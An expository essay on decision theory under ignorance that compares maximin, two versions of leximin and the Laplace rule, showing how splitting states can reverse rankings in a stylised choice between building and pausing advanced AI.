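# How the division of states and outcomes changes leximin rankings

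## Choosing between building and pausing AI without probabilities

Leximin is a rule for choosing between options when the decision-maker has no probabilities. It favors the option with the better worst case. If the worst cases are equally bad, it compares the next-worst cases, and so on until it finds a difference. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin" because the rule compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second.

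In most choices, one option's worst case is plainly worse than the other's, so leximin's later comparisons hardly matter. They matter a great deal when every option can end in the same catastrophe. Some people who work on advanced AI argue that building it could end in human extinction, and there is also an argument that pausing could, because somebody less careful might build it instead. If both arguments are right, the worst cases tie, and the ranking depends on how leximin breaks the tie. That can depend on seemingly minor decisions about how to divide the possibilities into states and which catastrophes to count as the same outcome.

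### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice with a table. Each row is an option the decision-maker can choose. Each column is a state, a way the world might be, which the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes as a contingency beyond the decision-maker's control. A row and a column together fix an outcome, and the decision-maker ranks the outcomes from worse to better. The states must form a partition of the possibilities, meaning that they exclude one another and leave no possibility out.

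*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives an example in which an investor can buy stock in one of five companies and the economy might follow one of three scenarios. Higher numbers are better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Company B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Company C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Company D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 |
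| Company E | 35 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

The investor knows every number in the table but has no idea which scenario will occur. This is a decision under ignorance, meaning that the decision-maker assigns no probabilities to the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, avoids the common alternative, "decisions under uncertainty", because it would seem to cover gambles with known odds as well. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "uncertainty" for cases like the investor's and reserves "ignorance" for cases where one cannot even list the possible outcomes.

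Company E never does better than Company A and does worse in two scenarios, so A dominates it. Decision theorists agree that one should not choose a dominated option, so E can be eliminated. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), it is harder to choose among the options that remain. Denœux applies five standard rules to the four remaining companies and gets five different rankings.

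### Maximin and catastrophic risk

One of those five rules is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced. It ranks options by their worst outcomes alone. Write $u_{ij}$ for the value of option $i$ in state $j$. Option $i$ is then at least as good as option $k$ exactly when

$$\min_j u_{ij} \ge \min_j u_{kj}.$$

Maximin ranks Company A first because its worst-case payoff, 23, is higher than the other companies' 22, 2 and 1. Company D ranks below it even though its worst-case payoff is only one point lower and it could yield 76.

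The rule requires very little information. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the decision-maker only has to rank the outcomes, without judging how much better one is than another. That suits threats on a scale nobody has experienced. But people propose maximin for catastrophic risks mainly because it guards against the catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between two deals. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would take the second deal.

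Gardiner defends maximin only when three conditions hold, which he borrows from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options that maximin rejects have outcomes one could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so that no one bases policy on a far-fetched disaster.

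Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks AI may meet the condition about probabilities. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. The chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years might be put at 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no past frequencies from which to estimate it, and Sunstein sees no good basis for choosing a number in any other way.

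Economists such as Milton Friedman would reply that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein accepts that choices can be read this way but doubts that this rules out real uncertainty. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and it does not follow that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also rejects treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because someone who knows nothing about the odds has no more reason to think them equal than unequal.

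Even so, Sunstein's support for maximin is limited. Eliminating the worst case for AI would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety. A society that spent money to remove each of twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He also suspects that total ignorance is rare, because regulators can often say that a risk is between 1% and 5%, even if they can't be more precise. He does reject the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, since that objection assumes the probabilities are known. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cost too much.

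Now suppose that both options can end in extinction. Neither worst case is worse than the other, so Sunstein's first requirement is not met. Rawls's conditions are not met either, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Maximin ranks the options equal because their worst outcomes are equally bad, regardless of their other outcomes. An option that leads to extinction in one state out of a thousand and to a golden age in the other 999 therefore ties with an option that leads to extinction in all of them. Hardly anyone would consider these two options equally good, and leximin's further comparisons are meant for such cases.

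### The dispute over a pause

The more familiar argument is that building AI risks extinction because a developer might produce a system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and too capable for anyone to stop. Pausing may also risk extinction, for two reasons. First, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that forgoing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is not a safe baseline. The world would still face other threats to its survival, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Second, the work could move to less scrupulous developers during a pause, and an unsafe system can presumably kill everyone no matter who builds it.

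Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. His calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when $(1-x) \cdot 1400 > 40$, that is, when $x$ is below roughly 97%. The calculation counts only people now alive and leaves out the option of waiting, which Bostrom takes up later in the paper. A decision-maker who cannot put a value or even a range on $x$ cannot use the calculation.

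And people close to the technology disagree enormously about $x$. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Their disagreement is a reason to ask how much one can conclude without a probability, though it does not prove that no probability is reasonable.

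In 2026, there are proposals both to slow AI development and to pause it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately. They want the "option to buy time" because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask for a pause now.

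Amodei signed the letter and has since set out his own position in two essays. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building too fast is reckless, but that not building forgoes the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. The concern about authoritarian powers is about who holds power, and it bears on extinction only if those powers also take less care. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage called for slowing down enough to get through safely. Anthropic has made a modest start on slowing down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using frontier-advancing models in research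 on improving later ones.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in Congress from Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In September, Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By the end of November, after the midterm elections, Lotz wrote that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift.

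### Build and Pause in three states

A simplified version of the choice is enough to show what leximin does. A government whose companies lead in AI can choose Build, which lets the companies go ahead, or Pause, which stops them. It considers three states.

- s1: the AI its companies would build is misaligned.
- s2: their AI would be safe, but a rival would build an unsafe one if they paused.
- s3: neither of these is the case.

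| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Pause | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Here 0 means extinction. Build leads to it in s1, where the companies' own AI kills everyone, and Pause leads to it in s2, where the rival's AI does. A 9 means safe AI with no dangerous rival, and a 5 means life continues without advanced AI and with diseases still uncured. A 4 means safe AI but a tense standoff with a rival, which this government considers slightly worse than having no advanced AI.

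State s2 is "a rival would build an unsafe AI if they paused", which is true or false whatever the government does. "A rival builds an unsafe AI" would not be a proper state, because whether it happens depends on whether the government pauses. The table leaves out the case where the companies' AI is misaligned and a rival would also build an unsafe one during a pause, because the example assumes that this cannot happen. Including it would add a column with 0 in both rows, which would change neither the tie nor the way leximin breaks it.

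Neither option dominates. Pause does better in s1, Build in s2 and s3. Maximin compares 0 with 0 and ranks the options equal. Leximin moves on to the next-worst outcomes, which are 4 for Build and 5 for Pause, and so it favours Pause. The 9, the best outcome anywhere in the table, never enters into it. (Two different rules go by the name leximin, one that counts every state and one that compares only the sets of possible outcomes, but on this table they agree.)

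The numbers are illustrative and only show the order of the outcomes, so replacing the 9 with 9,000 would give the same result. But the order matters, because a government that preferred the standoff to going without advanced AI might write 6 in place of 4, and leximin would then favour Build. The example is therefore no evidence that anyone should pause. It also leaves out Amodei's preferred course, building more slowly, which would need a third row.

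Whoever drew up the table also had to decide whether to count s2 as one state or two. The rival in s2 might be a foreign government that never agreed to the pause, or a company that carries on in secret. In either case, Build leads to 4 and Pause leads to 0. The government using the table could draw a single column for both possibilities, as above, or give each its own, without changing any fact about the world.

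## Two rules called leximin, one counting states and one comparing outcomes

Both leximin rules rank Pause above Build in the three-state table, where it doesn't matter whether an outcome that occurs in several states counts once or once for each state. How repeated outcomes are counted matters a great deal when one option leads to catastrophe in many more states than the other.

### The rule that counts states

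State-counting leximin compares two options by listing each option's outcomes from worst to best, with one entry per state, even when outcomes repeat. The option with the better outcome at the first place where the lists differ ranks higher. If the lists are identical, the options are equally good. Build's list is 0, 4, 9 and Pause's is 0, 5, 5. They first differ in second place, where Pause has 5 and Build has 4, so Pause ranks higher.

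In symbols, let $x_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th worst outcome of option $x$. Then $x$ ranks above $y$ exactly when there is some $k$ with

$$x_{(j)} = y_{(j)} \text{ for all } j<k \quad\text{and}\quad x_{(k)} > y_{(k)}.$$

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, define the same rule by counting. Let $C(x,a)$ be the number of states in which option $x$ leads to an outcome at level $a$. Then $x$ ranks above $y$ exactly when there is a level $a$ with

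$$C(x,b) = C(y,b) \text{ for all } b<a \quad\text{and}\quad C(x,a) < C(y,a).$$

The state-counting rule ranks two options by the worst outcome level that they yield in different numbers of states. The option that yields it in fewer states ranks higher. Blume and colleagues compare an option that yields 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states with one that yields 30, 10, 70 and 10. Both have a worst outcome of 10, but the first yields it in one state and the second in two, so the first ranks higher.

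The two definitions always agree. Suppose the sorted lists first differ at a place where $y$ has the lower outcome, $a$. The lists match before that place, and from there on $x$ has only outcomes better than $a$. So the options have equally many states at every level below $a$, but $y$ has more states at $a$. This makes $x$ better, because both options cover the same states, and $x$ must therefore have more of them at levels above $a$.

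State-counting leximin is easier to use when both options can end in extinction. It first compares how many catastrophic states each option has, meaning states in which the option leads to the worst outcome. Build and Pause have one each (s1 and s2, respectively), so the rule moves up to level 4, where Build has one state and Pause has none.

Leximin began as a rule for ranking social arrangements. Amartya Sen set it out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) as a lexicographic form of maximin. It favours the arrangement in which the worst-off person does better and, if the worst-off do equally well, compares the second worst-off, and so on. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, carried results about that rule over to decisions under ignorance by treating each state as a person and an option's outcome in that state as the person's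 welfare. The translation is mathematically exact, but the number of states depends on who draws up the decision table, whereas a society has a definite number of people.

Maskin also proved that a short list of requirements singles out the rule, provided that outcomes come in infinitely many grades:

- The options form a consistent ranking from best to worst.
- An option that is at least as good in every state and better in some state ranks higher.
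- Relabelling the states changes nothing.
- Adding states in which all the options do equally well changes nothing.
- Only the order of the outcomes matters, and not how far apart they are.
- The chooser sometimes turns down the option with the best best case.

Without the last requirement, one other rule is possible, the mirror image that starts from the best outcomes and works down. None of the requirements involves probability.

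### The rule that compares outcomes

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg gave an axiomatic basis for the other rule in 1984. As Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe it, the decision-maker knows only which outcomes each option could lead to. Build becomes the set {0, 4, 9}. Pause becomes {0, 5}, because life without advanced AI counts once even though it occurs in two states. (Equal numbers here stand for the same outcome. Whether extinction through one's own AI is the same outcome as extinction through a rival's is a separate question.)

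Outcome-set leximin compares the worst members of the two sets. If they are the same, it deletes that outcome from both sets and compares the worst remaining outcomes. Deleting the 0 leaves {4, 9} for Build and {5} for Pause, and Pause ranks higher because 5 is better than 4.

The sets can differ in size, so one may run out before the other. Under Pattanaik and Peleg's convention, the option with outcomes left over ranks higher. Suppose a temporary pause could lead to 0, 5 or 9, while Pause could lead only to 0 or 5. The rule deletes the 0 and then the 5 from both sets. Only the temporary pause has an outcome left, the 9, so it ranks higher. Two options tie only if their sets are identical.

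Adding a new outcome to an option's set raises the option's rank if the outcome is better than everything already in the set, and lowers it otherwise. For example, {0, 9} ranks above {0, 5, 9}, because the rule sets aside the 0 they share and then compares 9 with 5.

Outcome-set leximin is also the only rule that meets four requirements, if there are at least four outcomes. The first, dominance, is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The first half of dominance is the reason for the convention about sets that run out. The second, bottom independence, is the reason for deleting shared worst outcomes. For example, if {5} ranks above {4, 9}, it must still do so after both sets gain an outcome worse than 4. The third, neutrality, is that the ranking depends on the order of the outcomes and not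 on their labels. The fourth is that if two sets have no outcome in common, adding the same new outcome to both doesn't change a preference or tie between them.

Barberà and colleagues concede that ignoring the states loses information, but they give three reasons for doing it. The number of states that lead to an outcome may only reflect an arbitrary subdivision, in which case one may not want it to count. There may be too many states to keep track of. And behind a Rawlsian veil of ignorance, where people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it, it may be unclear how to tell states from outcomes.

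In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) sort models of decision-making by how much information they require. The most demanding models use states with probabilities, followed by those that use states ranked by plausibility, states alone, and no states at all. The last kind is for a decision-maker who can list an action's possible outcomes but cannot envision the circumstances that would produce them.

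Their example shows how ignoring the states can hide a reason to choose an action. In the first state, action A leads to the best of four outcomes and action B to the second best. In the second state, A leads to the third best and B to the worst. A is better in both states, which is a sufficient reason to choose it. Without the states, we know only that A could lead to the best or third best outcome and B to the second best or worst, so we can't compare them state by state. Outcome-set leximin still ranks A higher because third best is better than worst, but it does not always get such cases right.

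Informal statements of leximin are often ambiguous between two rules. If an option's outcomes are 0, 0 and 9, "the next-worst outcome" after the first 0 could be the second 0 or the 9. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a page of online course notes at jzhao.xyz, defines both rules. "Leximin" removes every copy of the minimum value, and "leximin*" removes only one. According to the notes, leximin violates dominance and leximin* does not.

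Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, a standard textbook, covers leximin alongside maximin in its chapter on ignorance. The University of Washington's *Reading Assignment 2* for that chapter has students rank three acts by maximin and leximin. Two of the acts yield 2, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 1. Maximin ranks them equally, and so would outcome-set leximin, because both acts have the outcome set {1, 2}. The exercise makes more sense if students are learning the counting rule, which ranks the first act higher.

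### Catastrophe in nine states out of ten

Suppose there are ten states. Option A leads to extinction in nine of them and to safe AI in the tenth. Option B leads to extinction in one and to safe AI in the other nine. As before, extinction is 0 and safe AI is 9.

State-counting leximin ranks B above A because B has one catastrophic state and A has nine. Outcome-set leximin ranks them equally because both have the same set of outcomes, {0, 9}. Maximin also ranks them equally, so in this case outcome-set leximin does not break the tie that made maximin look inadequate.

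The outcome-set version looks worse if B leads to life without advanced AI, a 5, in its nine good states. State-counting leximin still ranks B first, but outcome-set leximin now compares {0, 9} with {0, 5}, deletes the 0s and ranks A first. It ranks extinction in almost every state, with a golden age in one, above survival in almost every state, because 9 is better than 5.

Outcome-set leximin ignores how many states lead to catastrophe, while state-counting leximin uses that number, and uses it first when both options can end in catastrophe. But only which option has fewer catastrophic states matters, not how many fewer. B would win with two such states against three, or with one against nine, whatever happened in the other states.

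### Counting states is not measuring likelihood

The example gives no reason to treat "nine states in ten" as "a 90% chance". Suppose B's one catastrophic state is the tenth, in which A does well, and that this state has a probability of 99%, while the other nine share the remaining 1%. B then has a 99% risk of extinction and A a 1% risk. State-counting leximin would still rank B first, because B has one catastrophic state and A has nine. A decision-maker who knew these probabilities would have no reason to use leximin, but one who doesn't know them can't rule out being in this situation.

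Unlike state-counting leximin, some related rules use likelihood. Blume and colleagues describe a policy, taken from the economist John Chipman, for an investor who fears bankruptcy. The investor minimises the probability of ruin and, among options that tie, maximises expected wealth. If the ten states were equally likely, the first step would give the same ranking as counting catastrophic states. With the 99% state, the policy would favour A. Another rule, from the economist David Kelsey, uses only a ranking of states by likelihood, without numerical probabilities. It compares the options in the most likely state first, then in the second most likely, and so on.

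One could object that counting states treats them as equally likely, since it requires that relabelling states changes nothing. Gustafsson answers a version of this objection. He asks whether treating states symmetrically presupposes the Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected value. He thinks it doesn't, because maximin also treats states symmetrically. A rule can match equal probabilities in a simple symmetrical case without matching them in every case.

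That reply defends symmetry well in general, but state-counting leximin is closer to the Laplace rule than maximin is. Suppose the three states in the Build and Pause table are equally likely, and value extinction at −13, the standoff at −4, life without advanced AI at −1 and safe AI at 0. Build then has an expected value of about −5.7 and Pause has one of −5, so Pause wins, as it does under leximin. With these values, the Laplace rule agrees with state-counting leximin on every pair of options that lead to these four outcomes in three states, because the values fall so steeply that a loss at a lower level in one state outweighs any gains above that level in the other two.

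With more states, the values would have to be even steeper, so no single scale reproduces leximin in every table. The government also never had to choose the values, because leximin uses only the order of the outcomes. The objection is therefore wrong about how the rule works but largely right about its effect on any one table, where every state has equal weight.

Maskin's theorems also indicate that leximin and the Laplace rule treat states in the same way but differ in how they compare outcomes. The first four requirements on his list for leximin also appear in one of his characterisations of the Laplace rule. In that characterisation, outcomes have values that measure how much better one is than another. The remaining requirement is continuity, which rules out sudden reversals when those values change slightly.

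### When indifference violates dominance

So far, it has hardly mattered which state is catastrophic for B. It matters for judging outcome-set leximin's indifference. There are two possibilities:

| | State 1 | States 2 to 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Option B, if catastrophic in state 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Option B, if catastrophic in state 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If B's catastrophic state is state 1, which is also one of A's, B is as good as A in states 1 and 10 and better in the eight states between them. Strong statewise dominance requires preferring an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some state. It therefore requires preferring B, and outcome-set leximin violates it by being indifferent. If B's catastrophic state is state 10, each option is better than the other in some state, so strong statewise dominance doesn't rank them.

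Outcome-set leximin can even rank the dominated option first. Replacing extinction with life without advanced AI in state 2, one of A's nine extinction states, gives an option that is better than A in that state and the same in all the others. But the new option's set is {0, 5, 9} and A's is {0, 9}. Their worst outcomes tie, and A's second-worst is 9 rather than 5, so the rule ranks A higher. The rule does respect a weaker form of dominance. An option that is better in every state always wins, because its worst outcome is also better.

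Pattanaik and Peleg's dominance requirement does not prevent this, because it concerns adding outcomes to a set, not improving them state by state. A defender of the rule could reply that a decision-maker without a list of states cannot tell that B dominates A, and so makes no mistake by being indifferent. That reply is fair for the people Ben Larbi and colleagues have in mind, but it does not help a government that has already written down s1, s2 and s3.

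Even if such a government distrusts the number of states, it can see that B is better in the first version of the table without counting them. As Barberà and colleagues point out, one can compare states by containment. A leads to extinction in every state where B does, and also in at least one state where B does not. Outcome-set leximin discards this comparison along with the count.

State-counting leximin always satisfies strong statewise dominance. Suppose $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in every state and better in some. Among the states where $x$ is better, take one where $y$'s outcome is lowest, and call that outcome's level $a$. Below $a$, the two options have the same outcomes in the same states. Every state where $x$ is at level $a$ is also one where $y$ is at $a$, and $y$ is at $a$ in at least one more state, so the rule ranks $x$ above $y$.

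Gustafsson cites Sen, as well as Pattanaik and Peleg, for a single "Leximin Rule", and faults it for depending on how finely one divides the states. Only the rule that counts states has this fault, because splitting a state in two can change which option has fewer catastrophic states. If the outcomes stay the same, the split doesn't change the set of outcomes.

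## When splitting a state reverses the ranking

In the Build and Pause table, s2 covers two kinds of dangerous rival, a foreign government and a company working in secret. If the government drawing up the table lists them as separate states, every outcome stays the same, but Pause now has two catastrophic states and Build has one. State-counting leximin therefore ranks Build higher, although it ranked Pause higher on the original table.

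The government could then split s1 too. Its companies' AI might be misaligned because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because an employee tampered with it. In both states, Build leads to extinction and Pause leads to life without advanced AI. Each option now has two catastrophic states, so they tie on their 0s and Pause ranks higher on the next comparison, as it did originally. Adding a third kind of rival, such as a criminal group that steals the AI, puts Build ahead again.

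| States listed | Build | Pause | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 and s3 | 0, 4, 9 | 0, 5, 5 | Pause |
| s2 split in two | 0, 4, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | Build |
| s1 and s2 each split in two | 0, 0, 4, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | Pause |
| s1 split in two, s2 in three | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | Build |

Suppose s1 counts as $m$ states and s2 as $n$. Build then has $m$ catastrophic states and Pause has $n$, so Build wins if $n > m$ and Pause wins if $m > n$. If $m = n$, the comparison moves up to level 4, where Pause wins because Build has $n$ states there and Pause has none. The number of states s3 counts as makes no difference.

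An uneven split also makes all the other outcomes irrelevant. On the original table, the ranking depended on whether the government preferred life without advanced AI to a standoff. Once s2 is split in two and s1 is left whole, Build would win even if the standoff were barely better than extinction and Pause led to a golden age in s1 and s3.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) gives a smaller example of the same reversal. Alice wants to meet Bob at a concert but doesn't know whether he will go to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting him is worth 2 to her at the Bach concert and 1 at the Stravinsky concert, and missing him is worth 0. She could miss him whichever she chooses, so the worst cases tie. The second-worst outcomes are 2 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, so leximin favours Bach.

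Now suppose Alice splits the state in which Bob is a Stravinsky fan into two, one for each soccer team he might support. Bach now yields 2, 0 and 0, and Stravinsky yields 0, 1 and 1. The second-worst outcome is 0 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, so leximin favours Stravinsky. Nehama considers such a rule ill-defined, because Bob's soccer team affects nothing that Alice cares about. This example doesn't settle whether the difference between a foreign government and a secretive company is equally irrelevant.

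### Which rankings a split can reverse

Many rankings cannot be reversed by splitting states. For two options, $x$ and $y$, each catastrophic state is catastrophic only for $x$, only for $y$, or for both. However finely one splits a state that is catastrophic for both, the split adds the same number to each option's count of catastrophic states. The comparison between the counts therefore depends only on the states that are catastrophic for just one option.

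If each option has a catastrophic state that the other lacks, splitting can make either one win. Suppose $p$ states are catastrophic only for $x$ and $q$ only for $y$, and that $p$ is at least as large as $q$. Splitting one of $y$'s states into $p - q + 2$ parts gives $y$ a total of

$$(q - 1) + (p - q + 2) = p + 1$$

such states, one more than $x$ has, so $x$ wins. The same method works in the other direction.

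In the earlier ten-state example, leximin ranked option B, with one catastrophic state, above option A, with nine. If B's catastrophic state is state 10, where A does well, splitting that state into ten parts gives B ten catastrophic states to A's nine, and leximin ranks A above B. A larger difference in the number of catastrophic states would only mean that state 10 had to be split into more parts to reverse the ranking.

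If B's one catastrophic state is instead state 1, which is also catastrophic under A, then B's catastrophic states are a proper subset of A's and no split can reverse the ranking. Dividing state 1 into a million parts adds the same number of catastrophic states to both options, and dividing any of states 2 to 9 adds them only to A. B would still rank higher even if its nine good states led only to life without advanced AI while A led to a golden age in state 10. Neither option would then dominate the other, so the subset condition protects more rankings from reversal than dominance does.

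Merging states cannot reverse such a ranking either. One can merge two states without changing any outcomes only if each option has the same outcome in both. The merged state is therefore catastrophic for the same options as the original two, so A still has a catastrophic state that B lacks.

If both options lead to catastrophe in exactly the same states, their counts of catastrophic states match on every partition, and the same test applies to the next-worst outcome. The result then depends on the worst outcome that the two options produce in different states. If one option's states for that outcome are a proper subset of the other's, splitting cannot reverse the ranking. If each option produces that outcome in a state where the other doesn't, splitting can make either option win.

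This test is the same as the "protective criterion", an existing decision rule that Blume and colleagues describe alongside leximin. It ignores every state in which the two options do equally well and ranks the options by their worst outcomes in the remaining states. For example, suppose one option yields 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states and another yields 30, 40, 10 and 70. They do equally well in the first and third states. In the other two, the first option's worst outcome is 50 and the second's is 40, so the first ranks higher.

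State-counting leximin's ranking of two options stays the same under every split exactly when the protective criterion also ranks one of them higher. If only one option reaches the lowest level found in the states where they differ, the other option has that level in a proper subset of the first option's states, so both rules rank the other option higher whatever the partition. If both options reach that level, they must do so in different states, since otherwise they would agree there. They are then tied under the protective criterion, but leximin ranks the option with fewer such states on the list higher. Build and Pause differ in all three states, and each leads to 0 in one of them, so they are tied under the protective criterion.

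Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, draw the same distinction for choices with several criteria. They call the protective criterion DiscriMin and note that researchers in logic and in welfare economics proposed it independently. To compare two options by DiscriMin, we check, for each standard an option might have to meet, whether one option meets it on every criterion where the other does. Leximin only compares the number of criteria on which each option meets the standard.

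Their paper also shows why leximin's counting causes less trouble elsewhere. Five workers each receive one of five tasks. One assignment satisfies them to degrees 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and another to degrees 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The choice affects only the third and fifth workers, and the less satisfied of the two is at 0.6 either way, so DiscriMin does not rank the assignments. Leximin sorts the degrees and favours the second assignment, whose best-satisfied worker is at 0.8. If the fifth worker counted twice, the first assignment would win, because its fourth-lowest degree would be 0.7 and the second's would be 0.6. Splitting cannot cause this reversal, however, because a worker cannot be divided in two the way a government can divide s2.

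Splitting a state can also break an exact tie. Suppose one option yields 0 in the first of two states and 5 in the second, while another yields 5 in the first and 0 in the second. Leximin ranks them equally because their sorted lists of outcomes are identical. Splitting either state breaks the tie in favour of the option that yields 5 in that state. Two options stay tied under every division of the states only if they have the same outcome in each state.

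### Maskin's two requirements

Duplication invariance requires that splitting a state into two with identical outcomes never affect the ranking. It is property 12 on Maskin's list of requirements for choosing under ignorance. He takes it from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz and from the mathematician John Milnor, who called it the "deletion of repetitious states". Maskin thinks it captures complete ignorance better than any other requirement on his list. Someone who knows nothing about which state is actual has no basis for treating a possibility differently because it is listed as two states instead of one.

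State-counting leximin violates property 12, as the split of s2 shows, but it satisfies a weaker version, property 13. This property requires that splitting a state make no difference, but it applies only to choices where no outcome of one option is exactly as good as any outcome of another, even in a different state. It therefore doesn't apply to the choice between Build and Pause, because Build has a 0 in s1 and Pause has a 0 in s2. Pause's two 5s alone would not rule out the the choice, because both belong to the same option.

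Leximin meets property 13. If every outcome of $x$ is worse than every outcome of $y$, then the worst outcome of $x$ is worse than the worst outcome of $y$. Leximin therefore ranks $y$ above $x$ at its first comparison, as maximin does. Splitting a state repeats an outcome but doesn't change which outcome is worst, so the ranking stays the same.

Splitting can therefore change a leximin ranking only when the options' worst outcomes tie. If extinction through a rival's AI were even slightly better or worse than extinction through one's own, Build and Pause would have different worst outcomes, and splitting could not affect their ranking, even if some of their better outcomes tied. But leximin was supposed to improve on maximin in the cases where the worst outcomes tie.

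Property 13 may seem too weak to be of interest, but Maskin needs it when outcomes come in only a few grades. His characterisation of leximin by a short list of requirements assumed infinitely many grades. With only three, a slightly different rule also satisfies the list. Call the grades extinction, life without advanced AI, and safe AI. The rule agrees with leximin except that it prefers extinction in one state and safe AI in two others to life without advanced AI in all three. (States in which the two options do equally well can be added without affecting this exception.)

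Of the listed properties, only property 13 excludes this rule. Each option has the same outcome in the second state as in the third, so one can merge those states. The choice is then between an option that leads to extinction in one state and safe AI in the other, and an option that leads to life without advanced AI in both. The exception only applies to three states, so the rule now follows leximin and reverses its earlier ranking, even though no outcome of one option ties with any outcome of the other. Maskin proves that adding property 13 to the others leaves only leximin, however many grades there are.

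The Laplace rule, which treats the listed states as equally likely, fails both requirements. Denœux illustrates this with the investor choosing among five companies. The payoffs in the three scenarios add up to 123 for Company D, 121 for Company B and less for the others, so the rule selects D. If the first scenario is split according to whether there is life on Mars, its payoffs count twice. B's total rises to 170 and D's only to 145, so the rule selects B. If the investor then learns that Mars is lifeless, the choice returns to D.

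B and D have no payoffs in common, so this violates even property 13. Leximin, like maximin, would choose Company A with or without the split over life on Mars. Splitting a state can change the Laplace ranking whenever it changes the relative number of states favouring each option, but it can change the leximin ranking only if the options tie at the lowest level where their states differ.

Splitting a state never changes the maximin ranking, but adding a state in which both options lead to extinction makes them rank equally under maximin, whatever their ranking before. Adding such a state does not change their ranking under leximin or the Laplace rule.

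| | Strong statewise dominance | Splitting never matters (property 12) | Splitting never matters without ties (property 13) | States where the options agree cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| State-counting leximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of these rules combines strong statewise dominance with property 12, and an impossibility theorem limits how far any other rule can do so.

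### Copying every state equally often

Reversals require that one state gain more copies than another. Suppose someone divides every state into $k$ parts. Each option then has $k$ times as many states at every level as before. If $C(x,a)$ is again the number of states in which $x$ leads to level $a$, multiplying by $k$ leaves both the equalities and the inequality in the counting rule as they were:

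$$C(x,b) = C(y,b) \iff k\,C(x,b) = k\,C(y,b)$$

$$C(x,a) < C(y,a) \iff k\,C(x,a) < k\,C(y,a)$$

For example, doubling all three states in the original table gives 0, 0, 4, 4, 9, 9 for Build and 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 for Pause, so Pause wins on the third comparison. If we first split s2 in two and then double all four states, Build has two catastrophic states and Pause has four, so Build still wins. Uniform copying preserves the ranking given by the starting partition, so it can't be used to choose that partition.

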